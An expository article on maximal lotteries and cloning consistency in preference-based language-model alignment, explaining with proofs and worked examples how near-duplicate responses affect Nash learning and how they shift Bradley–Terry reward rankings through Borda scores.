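# Maximal lotteries and near-duplicate responses: cloning consistency in preference-based alignment

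## Background: choosing a response from pairwise comparisons

A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random among several options, using only a group's pairwise comparisons of them. On average, the group prefers no other choice to it, random or fixed. The idea comes from voting theory. It matters for language models because one family of training methods, Nash learning from human feedback, steers a model towards a maximal lottery over its own possible responses. Elections usually have a handful of candidates whom voters can tell apart, but a language model writes its own candidates and often repeats one in different words. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones and have studied how they affect the choice.

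Suppose a user asks a model for a one-line metaphor for time, and the developer samples eight answers. Five compare time to a river in different wordings, two call it a thief, and one calls it a loan that nobody can renew. The developer wants people to compare the answers, and wants the model to favour the ones they like. It would be odd to count the river five times just because the model happened to write it that often. The repetition may be evidence that the river is a good metaphor, but that evidence is about the text the model learned from, and the comparisons are meant to find out what annotators prefer.

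Five in eight is fairly high, but real samples do reach it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended queries to a range of models and found that a single model repeats itself even under aggressive sampling settings, and that different models often give strikingly similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) looked at ideas as well as textual similarity. The share of responses built on the most common idea averaged 0.68 for the topic of time and 0.625, or five in eight, for the Internet. For nine of the twelve topics, it was 0.42 or lower.

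Similarity scores support the same conclusion but need more careful interpretation. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity (a measure of how close two texts are once software has converted them into vectors) of 0.857 among one model's answers, against 0.657 among human answers to the same prompts. A high score does not prove that two answers are paraphrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that on roughly half of prompts, responses with different ideas scored above 0.7. The gap between models and people is harder to dismiss, though a uniform writing style could account for part of it.

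### Win rates, margins and cycles

Annotators compare responses, which are called alternatives. For two alternatives a and b, the win rate P(a over b) is the share of annotators who prefer a, with indifferent annotators counting half for each side. The margin M(a,b) is P(a over b) minus P(b over a). It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when more annotators prefer a than b. The margin matrix has one row and one column per alternative, with M(a,b) in row a and column b. Since M(b,a) is always −M(a,b), the entries below the diagonal mirror those above it with the signs flipped.

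Leave the wording aside for now and pretend that annotators care only about the image, so that there are three alternatives. Twenty annotators rank them. Nine put the thief first, then the river, then the loan. Seven prefer the river to the loan and the loan to the thief. The last four prefer the loan to the thief and the thief to the river. Counting heads, the thief beats the river 13 to 7, the river beats the loan 16 to 4, and the loan beats the thief 11 to 9. The margin matrix is then:

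| Margin of row over column | Thief | River | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| River | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Loan | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. In the table, it would be a row with only positive numbers off the diagonal, and there is no such row here. Combining the twenty annotators' rankings produces a cycle of majority preferences, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

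How often this happens depends on the number of alternatives. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that such cycles are probably not widespread in practice. It also cites simulations with 15 voters, under a standard model of political preferences, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% with fifty. These figures don't come from comparisons of model responses, but they suggest that a developer who samples many distinct responses per prompt may not find a Condorcet winner among them.

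### The maximal lottery

In a cycle, whichever single answer the developer picks, a majority would swap it for another. Germain Kreweras in 1965, and independently Peter Fishburn in 1984, got round this by allowing the choice to be random. Let p be a lottery, that is, a probability distribution over the alternatives. Its expected margin against an alternative y is the sum, over all alternatives x, of p(x) × M(x,y). The lottery is maximal if

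Σₓ p(x) M(x,y) ≥ 0 for every alternative y.

Checking single alternatives is enough, because the expected margin against any rival lottery is an average of these sums. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, describe maximal lotteries as "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners". If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery must give it probability 1. Every other alternative has a negative margin against the winner, so giving any of them positive probability makes the lottery's expected margin against the winner negative, which violates the inequality.

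Maximal lotteries can also be described through a two-player game. Each player names a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player receives the margin of their response over the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and the margins only change sign when they trade places. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each player has a best randomised strategy, and the symmetry makes the value of the game zero, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes in applying the rule to the evaluation of AI agents. A strategy guarantees an expected payoff of at least zero against every reply exactly when it is a lottery that satisfies the inequality. Maximal lotteries are therefore the Nash equilibrium strategies of this margin game, so if both players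 use one, neither can gain by switching.

This shows that a maximal lottery exists and gives a practical way to compute it by linear programming. More than one can exist when the margins contain ties, but Brandl and colleagues point out that this almost never happens, and cannot happen when an odd number of voters submit strict rankings.

For a three-way cycle no software is necessary. Say a beats b by a margin of u, b beats c by v, and c beats a by w, all positive. The three conditions are:

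- against a: p(c)·w − p(b)·u ≥ 0
- against b: p(a)·u − p(c)·v ≥ 0
- against c: p(b)·v − p(a)·w ≥ 0

No probability can be zero. If p(a) were zero, the second line would force p(c) to zero as well, which leaves b alone, and b loses to a. The same reasoning applies to b and to c. Next, the lottery's expected margin against itself is zero, since every M(x,y) cancels against its mirror image M(y,x). That zero is a weighted average of the three left-hand sides, none of which is negative and all of which have positive weight, so each of them must equal zero. Solving the three equations gives

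p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = v : w : u.

If a is the thief, b the river and c the loan, then u = 0.3, v = 0.6 and w = 0.1. The thief therefore gets probability 0.6, the river 0.1 and the loan 0.3.

Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. The river has the most lopsided win in the table, yet it gets the least probability. Its win benefits the thief instead, because only the loan beats the thief, and the loan's heavy defeat by the river makes it riskier for an opponent to play.

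The Borda score is a more familiar way to use the same data. It is an alternative's average win rate against opponents drawn from the candidate distribution, so it depends on which opponents are included and how often each appears. If each image appears once and is compared with the other two, the river scores 0.575, the thief 0.55 and the loan 0.375. The river therefore has the highest Borda score but the lowest probability in the maximal lottery. This difference matters in practice because reward models fitted in the usual way, with the Bradley–Terry formula, rank responses by Borda score under idealised conditions.

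### Why Nash learning aims at a maximal lottery

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, first fits a reward model that assigns each response a single score and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Single scores cannot represent a cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the win rate between them. They look for the policy π (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that maximises the minimum, over rival policies π′, of P(π over π′), the chance that an annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Because the two win rates in any pair sum to one, P(π over π′) equals one half plus half the expected margin. Shifting and rescaling a game's payoffs in this way does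 not change its best strategies, so for a fixed prompt and a finite candidate set (the responses under comparison), the target policy is the maximal lottery. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state this equivalence in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove it for the set of all texts up to a maximum length, provided that indifferent annotators choose between the two responses at random. The equivalence holds only for the unregularised objective. In practice, a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy changes the target policy.

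Munos and colleagues give a small example that shows the benefit of changing the target. Three types of annotator, in nearly equal numbers, each have one strong preference, and together their preferences form a cycle among three responses. If the first type's share is 1/3 − ε, for some small ε, the equilibrium gives the responses probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε, which matches the three-cycle formula. A policy trained on single scores would put all its probability on the first response when ε is slightly positive and on the second when it is slightly negative, so a tiny change in the annotator pool would completely change the model's behaviour.

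Training can get close to the equilibrium, at least in a toy setting. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons among the answers "red", "green" and "blue", generated from a population with cyclic preferences. A self-play method from the Nash family gave each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-based method settled on one colour, green in that run, with probability close to 1. The experimenters fixed the three one-word answers in advance, so the experiment included no paraphrases. It is decent evidence that such training can find the maximal lottery over a given list of alternatives, but it doesn't show what happens when the alternatives are whatever responses a model writes.

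### Vote splitting and the idea of clones

Concern about repeated alternatives predates language models. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with an example from Tideman's childhood. When he was twelve, his classmates nominated him and a girl named Michelle for class treasurer. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes, against 12 for Michelle and 11 for Charlotte. If all of Charlotte's supporters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot. In that case, Charlotte's nomination changed the winner by splitting the vote between two similar candidates, even though no voter's preferences had changed.

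Under other rules, near-duplicates help a candidate instead of hurting it. Tideman observes that adding a second candidate whom every voter ranks immediately below the first raises the first candidate's relative Borda score. So no fixed correction, such as a bonus for groups with many near-duplicates, could suit every rule.

He calls such candidates clones. Informally, a group of candidates are clones if no voter places an outsider among them, meaning that each voter's preference between an outsider and a member is the same for every member. Two responses are near-duplicates if they are close in wording or meaning, but whether they are also clones depends on the annotators' preferences. The five river metaphors would be clones if every annotator who prefers the thief to one of them prefers it to all five, and likewise for the loan. If some annotators rank one clumsy river metaphor below the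 thief but the other four above it, the five together are not clones.

A good rule should still respond to some new alternatives. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a three-voter example in which two voters prefer A to B, so the maximal lottery picks A with certainty. Adding C, which beats A and loses to B, makes the lottery uniform and raises B's probability from 0 to 1/3. This change seems reasonable because C is not a clone of A or B, and its majority results against them point in opposite directions. A sixth wording of the river that is a true clone would add no new information about how voters compare the thief or the loan with the river. Cloning consistency, which formalizes Tideman's demand for rules that choose at random, requires the thief to stay at 0.6 and the loan at 0.3 whether the river appears once or five times.

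## How a maximal lottery divides probability among exact clones

The lottery gives the thief metaphor probability 0.6 and the loan metaphor 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the five river metaphors. Cloning consistency fixes that total but not how it is divided among the five wordings. One wording could get all of it, each could get 0.02, or the clumsiest could get the largest share. A stronger condition, composition consistency, also determines the division. Maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions, and the proof uses little more than the skew-symmetry of the margin matrix, meaning that M(b,a) is always −M(a,b).

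### Components and the two conditions

A group of alternatives is a component if its members appear consecutively in every annotator's ranking. Tideman called such alternatives clones. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced the word "component" in 1996, apparently without knowing Tideman's paper, and the two literatures then developed mostly separately. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) clarify how the two relate and point out that the definitions coincide when voters submit rankings.

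Components can nest. If two of the five river metaphors differ only by a comma, and annotators also keep those two adjacent, the pair forms a component inside the larger one. Components can also overlap. If some annotators rank a short, a medium and a long response from shortest to longest, and the rest rank them from longest to shortest, then the short and medium responses form a component, and so do the medium and long ones.

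To state the conditions, let B be a component in a set A of alternatives, and let A′ contain the outsiders plus a single representative b of B. Write R for the annotators' rankings of A, and R|A′ for the same rankings after deleting everything outside A′. A rule f turns rankings into a set of lotteries, which usually has just one member but can have more when there are ties. The rule is cloning-consistent if, for every such component,

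{(p(x)) for x outside B : p ∈ f(R)} = {(p(x)) for x outside B : p ∈ f(R|A′)}.

Each response outside the clone group has the same probability whether the whole group is present or only its representative. Since probabilities sum to one, the group's total probability must equal what the representative would get if it were the only clone present.

Composition consistency also takes account of what annotators think of the clones relative to each other. Take a lottery p over A′ and a lottery q over B. Their product, written p ×_b q, gives each outsider x the probability p(x) and each clone y the probability p(b) × q(y). The rule is composition-consistent if

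f(R) = f(R|A′) ×_b f(R|B).

Brandl and colleagues illustrate the formula with an outsider a and two clones, b and b′. Suppose a rule splits the probability equally between a and the clone group, and would give b two thirds and b′ one third if they were the only alternatives. The full lottery must then assign 1/2 to a, 1/3 to b and 1/6 to b′. Brandl and Brandt keep both definitions in their 2026 restatement, which counts individual voters where the original used fractions of an electorate.

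In an example that Maura-Rivero and colleagues borrow, people choose between the words "dog" and "cat", and then someone adds "feline". Cloning consistency requires that "feline" take probability only from "cat". Composition consistency also requires that "cat" and "feline" divide their share in the same proportions as if "dog" were not an option.

A rule can satisfy cloning consistency and still make a poor choice among the clones. Berker and colleagues show this with the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes on to each voter's next choice. Twelve voters rank four candidates, two of them clones:

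| 3 voters | 2 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
| a₂ | a₁ | c | a₂ |
| b | b | a₂ | a₁ |
| c | c | a₁ | b |

Candidate a₂ is eliminated first, then c, and a₁ beats b by 8 votes to 4. Without a₂, a₁ would still have won, so the clone has not spoiled the election. But nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁, and a composition-consistent version of the rule would have elected a₂. Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies the older clone condition, and that the converse fails for several well-known rules, including the Schulze method and Split Cycle. If the candidates were drafts of a text, a rule that meets only the older condition might reliably choose the right idea but pick the draft of it that most people like less.

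### The proof

Brandl and colleagues prove in a few lines of linear algebra that maximal lotteries are composition-consistent. The proof below takes the same approach but tests a lottery against one alternative at a time.

Let B be a component and x an alternative outside it. Each annotator ranks x either above every clone in B or below every clone in B, so the margin M(x,y) is the same for every y in B. Call this margin m(x). Replacing B with a single alternative β, with M(x,β) = m(x), gives an outer game over β and the alternatives outside B. The inner game is over the clones in B and uses only their margins against each other.

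Let p be a maximal lottery of the outer game and q a maximal lottery of the inner game. Together they define a lottery r over the full set, with r(x) = p(x) for an outsider x and r(y) = p(β) × q(y) for a clone y.

All the clones have the same margin against an outsider x, and their probabilities under r add up to p(β), so together they contribute what β contributes in the outer game. The expected margin of r against x therefore equals that of p, which is at least zero.

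Against a clone y, the expected margin of r is

Σ p(x) m(x) + p(β) × Σ q(z) M(z,y),

where x runs over the outsiders and z over the clones. The sum over outsiders is p's expected margin against β, since β has a margin of zero against itself. The sum over clones is q's expected margin against y. Neither is negative, because p and q are maximal. So r is maximal, and every product of an outer and an inner solution is a maximal lottery of the full game.

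It remains to show that no other maximal lotteries exist. Let r be any maximal lottery over the full set, let p(β) be the total probability that r gives to B, and let p(x) = r(x) for the outsiders. If p(β) is zero, the inequalities for r against the outsiders and against any one clone are those of the outer game, so p is maximal there. Any maximal q works for the inner game because it is multiplied by zero.

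If p(β) is positive, define q(y) = r(y) / p(β). Write S for p's expected margin against β and Q(y) for q's expected margin against the clone y. Because r is maximal,

S + p(β) × Q(y) ≥ 0 for every clone y.

We average these inequalities, weighting the one for clone y by q(y). The average of the Q(y) is q's expected margin against itself, which is zero by skew-symmetry, so S ≥ 0. Therefore p does at least as well as β. It also does at least as well as each outsider, because r does, so p is a maximal lottery of the outer game.

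It remains to show that q is maximal as well. The expected margin of p against itself is also zero, and p has no negative margin against any single alternative. As in the three-way cycle, its margin must then be zero against every alternative with positive probability. This includes β, so S = 0. The displayed inequality then reduces to p(β) × Q(y) ≥ 0, so Q(y) ≥ 0 for every clone y, and q is a maximal lottery of the inner game.

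The maximal lotteries of the full set are therefore exactly the products, as composition consistency requires. Cloning consistency follows from this result when we consider only the probabilities of alternatives outside the group. If the group contains smaller components, the same step applies within it.

### Equal margins are enough

The proof uses adjacency only to conclude that an outsider has the same margin against every clone, which is a weaker condition. Suppose ten annotators rank the thief and two wordings of the river. Six put the thief above both wordings, and two put it below both. Another ranks the first wording above the thief and the second below it, and the last does the reverse. The thief beats each wording 7 to 3. The wordings aren't a component, because two annotators place the thief between them, but a maximal lottery treats them exactly as if they were. Brandl and Brandt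 also note that alternatives with identical margins need not form a component of the underlying rankings.

This is helpful for preference data from language models because annotators usually compare two responses at a time and never submit a full ranking. Their comparisons estimate win rates, but don't directly show whether two responses are adjacent in an annotator's ranking.

The condition can't be weakened further to require only that the majorities go the same way, because a maximal lottery also depends on the size of each win. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier had a separate definition for tournaments, in which only the winner of each pairwise contest matters. A group is a component of a tournament if all its members beat the same outsiders and lose to the same outsiders. Berker and colleagues suspect that some later authors called components a looser notion than clones because they confused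 this definition with the one for rankings. Two responses that beat the thief by margins of 0.1 and 0.5 belong to the same component, but swapping one for the other can change the lottery. The tournament definition is sufficient for Kreweras's original version of the rule, which replaced every margin by its sign.

Whether paraphrases have equal margins in practice is an empirical question, and small differences can matter. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that any voting rule that reduces to majority rule on two alternatives fails the corresponding condition for approximate clones, no matter how close they are to exact clones.

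### A worked example

Ten annotators rank three alternatives. Four rank them a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, two rank them c, a, b, and one ranks them c, b, a. The pairwise margins are M(a,b) = 0.2, M(b,c) = 0.4 and M(c,a) = 0.2. The three-cycle formula gives a, b and c probabilities in the ratio 0.4 : 0.2 : 0.2, so the maximal lottery is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

Now replace a by clones. By the product formula, b and c stay at 1/4 each and the clones share the remaining half according to the inner game:

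| Inside the group | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clones | 1/2 | – | – | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A majority prefers a₁ to a₂ | 1/2 | 0 | – | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a₁ and a₂ tie | t | 1/2 − t | – | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cycle with margins 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cycle with margins 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When there are two clones, the one preferred by a majority, however small, gets all of the pair's probability. Suppose there are a thousand annotators in the same proportions, and 501 prefer a₁ to a₂ while 499 prefer a₂. The margin is 0.002, and a₁ gets the pair's entire half. If a small probability δ moved from a₁ to a₂, the contributions of b and c against a₁ would cancel, so the lottery's expected margin against a₁ would be −0.002δ. A maximal lottery cannot have a negative expected margin against any response. If two annotators switched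 from a₁ to a₂, a₂ would get the half instead.

So the group's total is stable, but the choice of wording can depend on a couple of annotators. When annotators are so evenly divided, choosing the less popular wording barely affects the overall win rate. Putting the group's entire half on a₂ by mistake lowers the lottery's expected margin against a₁ by only 0.001, so annotators would prefer the lottery's choice 49.95% of the time instead of 50%. Because the loss is so small, a training run that gets close to the equilibrium may receive almost no signal about which clone is right. A developer could then see accurate totals for each idea but a fairly arbitrary choice of wording within it.

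When two clones tie exactly, any t between 0 and 1/2 gives a maximal lottery. The clones then have identical rows in the margin matrix, so how the lottery divides probability between them makes no difference against any opponent. Exact ties are rare among distinct candidates in an election, but they are easy to produce with text. If a developer lists two word-for-word copies of a response as separate alternatives, annotators have no reason to prefer one, and counting each annotator as half a vote for each copy gives a margin of zero. The training algorithm and its starting point then determine how often each copy appears, because the definition of a maximal lottery leaves the split open.

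When three clones form a cycle, none of them can receive the group's whole share of the probability. If a₁ beats a₂ by 0.01, a₂ beats a₃ by 0.02 and a₃ beats a₁ by 0.01, the cycle formula gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of that share. Only the ratios of the internal margins matter, so dividing all three by a hundred would leave the lottery unchanged, even though annotators would then be almost indifferent between the clones.

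Among the eight metaphors for time, if the five rivers are clones and a majority prefers one of them to each of the other four, that one gets probability 0.1 and the other four get zero. The thief that a majority prefers to the other gets 0.6, and the loan keeps 0.3, so only three of the eight answers have positive probability. Maximal lotteries typically concentrate probability in this way, with or without clones. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which, on average, fewer than four received positive probability. A developer who wants the model to vary its phrasing needs some other source of variety.

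### Comparison with random dictatorship

Random dictatorship picks one annotator at random and outputs that annotator's favourite response. Every annotator has an equal chance of deciding, and none can gain by misreporting their preferences. The rule is also cloning-consistent, because a new clone can take first places only from members of its own group, so the group's total number of first places stays the same.

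It fails composition consistency because it divides a group's probability by first-choice shares, which depend only on the annotators who rank the group at the top. In the single-transferable-vote example, five of the twelve voters have a clone of a as their favourite, three choosing a₁ and two choosing a₂. For the maximal lottery, the outer margins are 1/3 for a over b, 1/2 for b over c and 1/6 for c over a, and a₂ beats a₁ in the inner game by nine votes to three.

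| Rule | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Random dictatorship gives a₁ more probability than a₂, although three quarters of the voters prefer a₂. If the two clones were the only candidates, the same rule would give a₂ three quarters of the probability. The results differ because the seven voters whose favourite is b or c affect the split between the clones only when b and c are not candidates.

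If two clones are the only alternatives and two thirds of annotators prefer one, random dictatorship gives that clone probability 2/3 and the other 1/3, while the maximal lottery gives the preferred clone probability 1. Proportional division is appealing because the minority gets its way some of the time, but Brandl and colleagues cite a comparison by Fishburn and Gehrlein in which majority rule did better on expected voter satisfaction. The choice of rule matters little for two phrasings of the same metaphor. It would matter more if the clones differed in something annotators care about, which the definition allows, since clones only have to stand in the same relation to the other alternatives.

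Random dictatorship is also less robust than the maximal lottery when clones have equal margins but are not adjacent in every annotator's ranking. In the example where the thief beats each river wording 7 to 3, random dictatorship gives the thief probability 0.7 when only one wording is present. Adding the other wording lowers this to 0.6, because one annotator who had ranked the thief first ranks the added wording above it. The maximal lottery gives the thief probability 1 in both cases.

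Maura-Rivero and colleagues liken a language model before preference training to a random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote the training text, each with influence in proportion to how much they wrote. The comparison is loose, because few of those people were giving their favourite answer to the prompt at hand. When Nash learning replaces the pretrained distribution, a phrase's frequency in the original text no longer determines its share, and annotators with no interest in the river help to decide which river metaphor the model uses.

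### Other rules that resist clones

The main theorem of Brandl and colleagues is that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency, given some background conditions. These conditions include continuity and a single outcome in almost all cases. Population consistency requires that if two separate electorates would both choose some lottery, their union should choose it too. Cloning consistency can replace composition consistency if the rule must also select a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. No rule that selects a set of winners without randomisation, and meets the background conditions, satisfies both population consistency and cloning consistency. Borda's rule, for instance, satisfies population consistency but is vulnerable to clones.

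Brandl and Brandt extend these results to electorates with finitely many voters. They show that their uniqueness theorem requires infinitely many possible alternatives. The set of all texts up to some maximum length is finite, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a language model's responses. However, they report that with finitely many possible alternatives, any rule meeting the conditions still chooses approximately maximal lotteries.

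The theorem depends heavily on population consistency, as a small change to the rule shows. Cubing every margin before solving the game keeps the matrix skew-symmetric and equal margins equal, so the proof of composition consistency still holds unchanged. In the worked example, the margins 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.008, 0.064 and 0.008, and the lottery becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Using only the signs of the margins, as Kreweras did, would give a third each. All three versions are immune to clones, but a and its clones together get a third of the probability with signs, half with the original margins and four fifths with cubes.

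The cubed version lacks population consistency. When two electorates of equal size merge, the new margins are the averages of the old ones. A lottery with a non-negative expected margin in each electorate keeps it after averaging, which proves that ordinary maximal lotteries are population-consistent. This proof doesn't work for cubed margins, because the cube of an average is generally not the average of the cubes, and with four or more alternatives the property itself can fail. Any reason for a developer to prefer ordinary margins to cubed ones must therefore come from how the rule should behave when it pools groups of annotators, not from how it handles near-duplicates.

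Non-random rules can also be composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues give a procedure that makes any rule composition-consistent if it treats candidates symmetrically. The procedure arranges the components in a tree according to how they nest, runs the original rule on the largest groups, and then runs it again inside each winning group. The converted version of the single transferable vote elects a₂ in the twelve-voter example. But the conversion can destroy monotonicity, the guarantee that moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. This can happen because one changed ranking can break up a component, which changes the tree and therefore the sequence of contests.

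## How clones shift Borda scores and learned rewards

Most preference training fits a reward model rather than aiming at a maximal lottery, and under idealised conditions the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the other responses, so an answer sampled twice counts twice in that average. The extra copy can change which response gets the highest reward, even if the copied answer had no chance of winning.

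### The score depends on the opponents

In a traditional Borda election with m candidates, each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. A candidate thus gets one point from a voter for each rival that voter ranks below it, so pairwise comparisons are enough to compute the totals. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* shows that a candidate's total is half the sum of its pairwise vote margins, plus a constant that is the same for every candidate.

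With language models, something has to supply the opponents. Fix a prompt and let D be the distribution from which the comparison responses come. Halpern and colleagues define the score as

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) × P(y over z),

where a response ties with itself, so P(y over y) is 1/2. If D gives every alternative the same weight, the ranking is the traditional one. If D gives one alternative more weight, results against that alternative count for more. A maximal lottery uses the same win rates but has to do at least as well as every possible opponent, so D plays no part in it.

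Now add exact copies of some response c until the new copies make up a share q of the candidates. Each original response's score becomes

(1 − q) × Borda(y) + q × P(y over c).

Each response's score moves towards its win rate against c. Responses that beat c heavily gain the most, and c's own score moves towards 1/2 because its copies tie with it.

The metaphors for time show how large this effect can be. If each image appears once, the river scores 0.550, the thief 0.533 and the loan 0.417. These scores differ slightly from the earlier figures, which left out self-comparisons. If D instead follows the developer's sample of five rivers, two thieves and a loan, and wordings of the same image tie, the thief scores 0.588, the river 0.500 and the loan 0.325. The river loses its lead because most opponents are now rivers, which the thief usually beats and another river only ties.

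### Why a Bradley–Terry reward ranks by Borda score

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a reward r(y) and predicts that annotators prefer y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The predicted split is even when the rewards are equal and becomes more lopsided as the gap between them grows. A developer fits the model by choosing the rewards that make the annotators' choices most likely.

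Suppose there is unlimited data and each response can have any reward at all, independently of the others. Both responses in a comparison come from D. The fit then minimises the loss

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Each response y appears in this sum once as the preferred response and once as the rejected one. Differentiating with respect to r(y) and combining the two contributions gives

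D(y) × Σ_z D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)].

At a minimum r*, this is zero for every y that D can produce. Dividing by D(y) and rearranging,

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) × σ(r*(y) − r*(z)).

So the fitted model matches each response's average win rate exactly, even if it gets individual win rates wrong. Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) × σ(t − r*(z)). The equation then becomes Borda(y) = f(r*(y)), and f is strictly increasing because σ is. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

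The proof assumes that the loss has a finite minimum. It has none if annotators unanimously prefer one response to all the others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows. Developers usually add a penalty on large rewards to prevent this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, each response's actual average win rate equals its fitted average win rate plus a positive multiple of its reward. This sum rises with the reward, so ranking responses by reward still ranks them by Borda score.

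According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo had the average-win-rate equation in 1929, and several later writers rediscovered it, all assuming that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to language models in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which treats differences between annotators as "hidden context" unavailable to the reward model. The result is now widely accepted. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, concludes that every preference-learning objective contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose one.

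Real reward models break some of the assumptions. A single neural network scores every response, so changing one reward changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues in which a reward model restricted to a linear function of fixed features ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. This can't happen with an unrestricted fit. Some developers also replace the win rates with majority labels before fitting, which changes the rule from Borda's to Copeland's. Copeland's rule scores a response by the number of pairwise contests it wins, so adding clones can change its scores too. In the cycle of metaphors, each image wins one contest, but adding a second copy of the loan gives the river two wins and leaves the thief with one.

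### A duplicate that changes the top response

The smallest example has three responses, where 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 55% prefer a to c, and 70% prefer b to c. A majority prefers a to each of the others, so a is the Condorcet winner. The developer then adds an exact duplicate of c, which ties with c.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against each c | Score with one c | Score with two |
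|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.533 | 0.575 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.438 |

Cloning c changes the top response from a to b, although no annotator changed their mind and most still prefer a to b. This happens because b does better than a against c, and that advantage now counts twice. The maximal lottery assigns probability 1 to a before and after the cloning.

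Whether b overtakes a depends on the share of opponents that are copies of c, not on the number of copies. If a and b are equally common, b overtakes a once that share exceeds 40%. The share is a third with one copy of c and half with two.

We can solve the Bradley–Terry equations for this example with r(a) set to 0, since only differences between rewards matter. With one copy of c, b gets a reward of about −0.07 and c about −0.55. With two copies, b gets about +0.10 and each c about −0.46. The true share of annotators who prefer a to b is 60% in both cases, but the first fit predicts 52% and the second predicts 47%, so the second wrongly ranks b above a. One number per response cannot match all the win rates at once, and the fit trades accuracy on the a–b comparison for accuracy on the more numerous comparisons with c.

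Training can magnify even a gap of 0.10. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal trained policy as proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(β × r(y)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty for departing from the reference. If the reference policy gives a and b equal probability and β is 20, the trained model produces a about four times as often as b before the duplication, but b about eight times as often as a afterwards.

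### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues produced a reversal like this in trained language models. Besides the cyclic population described earlier, they simulated a population of five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first.

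For each comparison, the experimenters drew two colours at random, then a person, and recorded which colour that person preferred. As before, they trained one copy of the model with a fitted reward model and another by self-play, which rewards an answer by how often people prefer it to the policy's other answers. They also ran both methods with green removed from the prompt and the data.

With only red and blue available, both methods gave blue almost all the probability. When green was an option, the self-play model stayed with blue, but the reward-trained model switched almost entirely to red. Borda's rule predicts the switch. Blue leads red by 3 points to 2 without green, but adding green puts red ahead with 7 points, to 6 for blue and 2 for green.

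The two methods weren't tested under identical conditions. Both runs used the same pairwise comparisons, but the self-play run used their win rates directly, while the other run fitted a reward model to them. A tenth of each self-play batch was also sampled uniformly from the three colours. These differences could affect how reliably each method finds its target. The Borda totals, rather than these differences, explain why the reward-trained model changed its answer when green appeared.

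Green, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues present as an irrelevant alternative, is also a clone of red because all five people rank it immediately below red. The experiment therefore tests cloning consistency, and the test is fairly demanding because the clone is clearly worse than the original.

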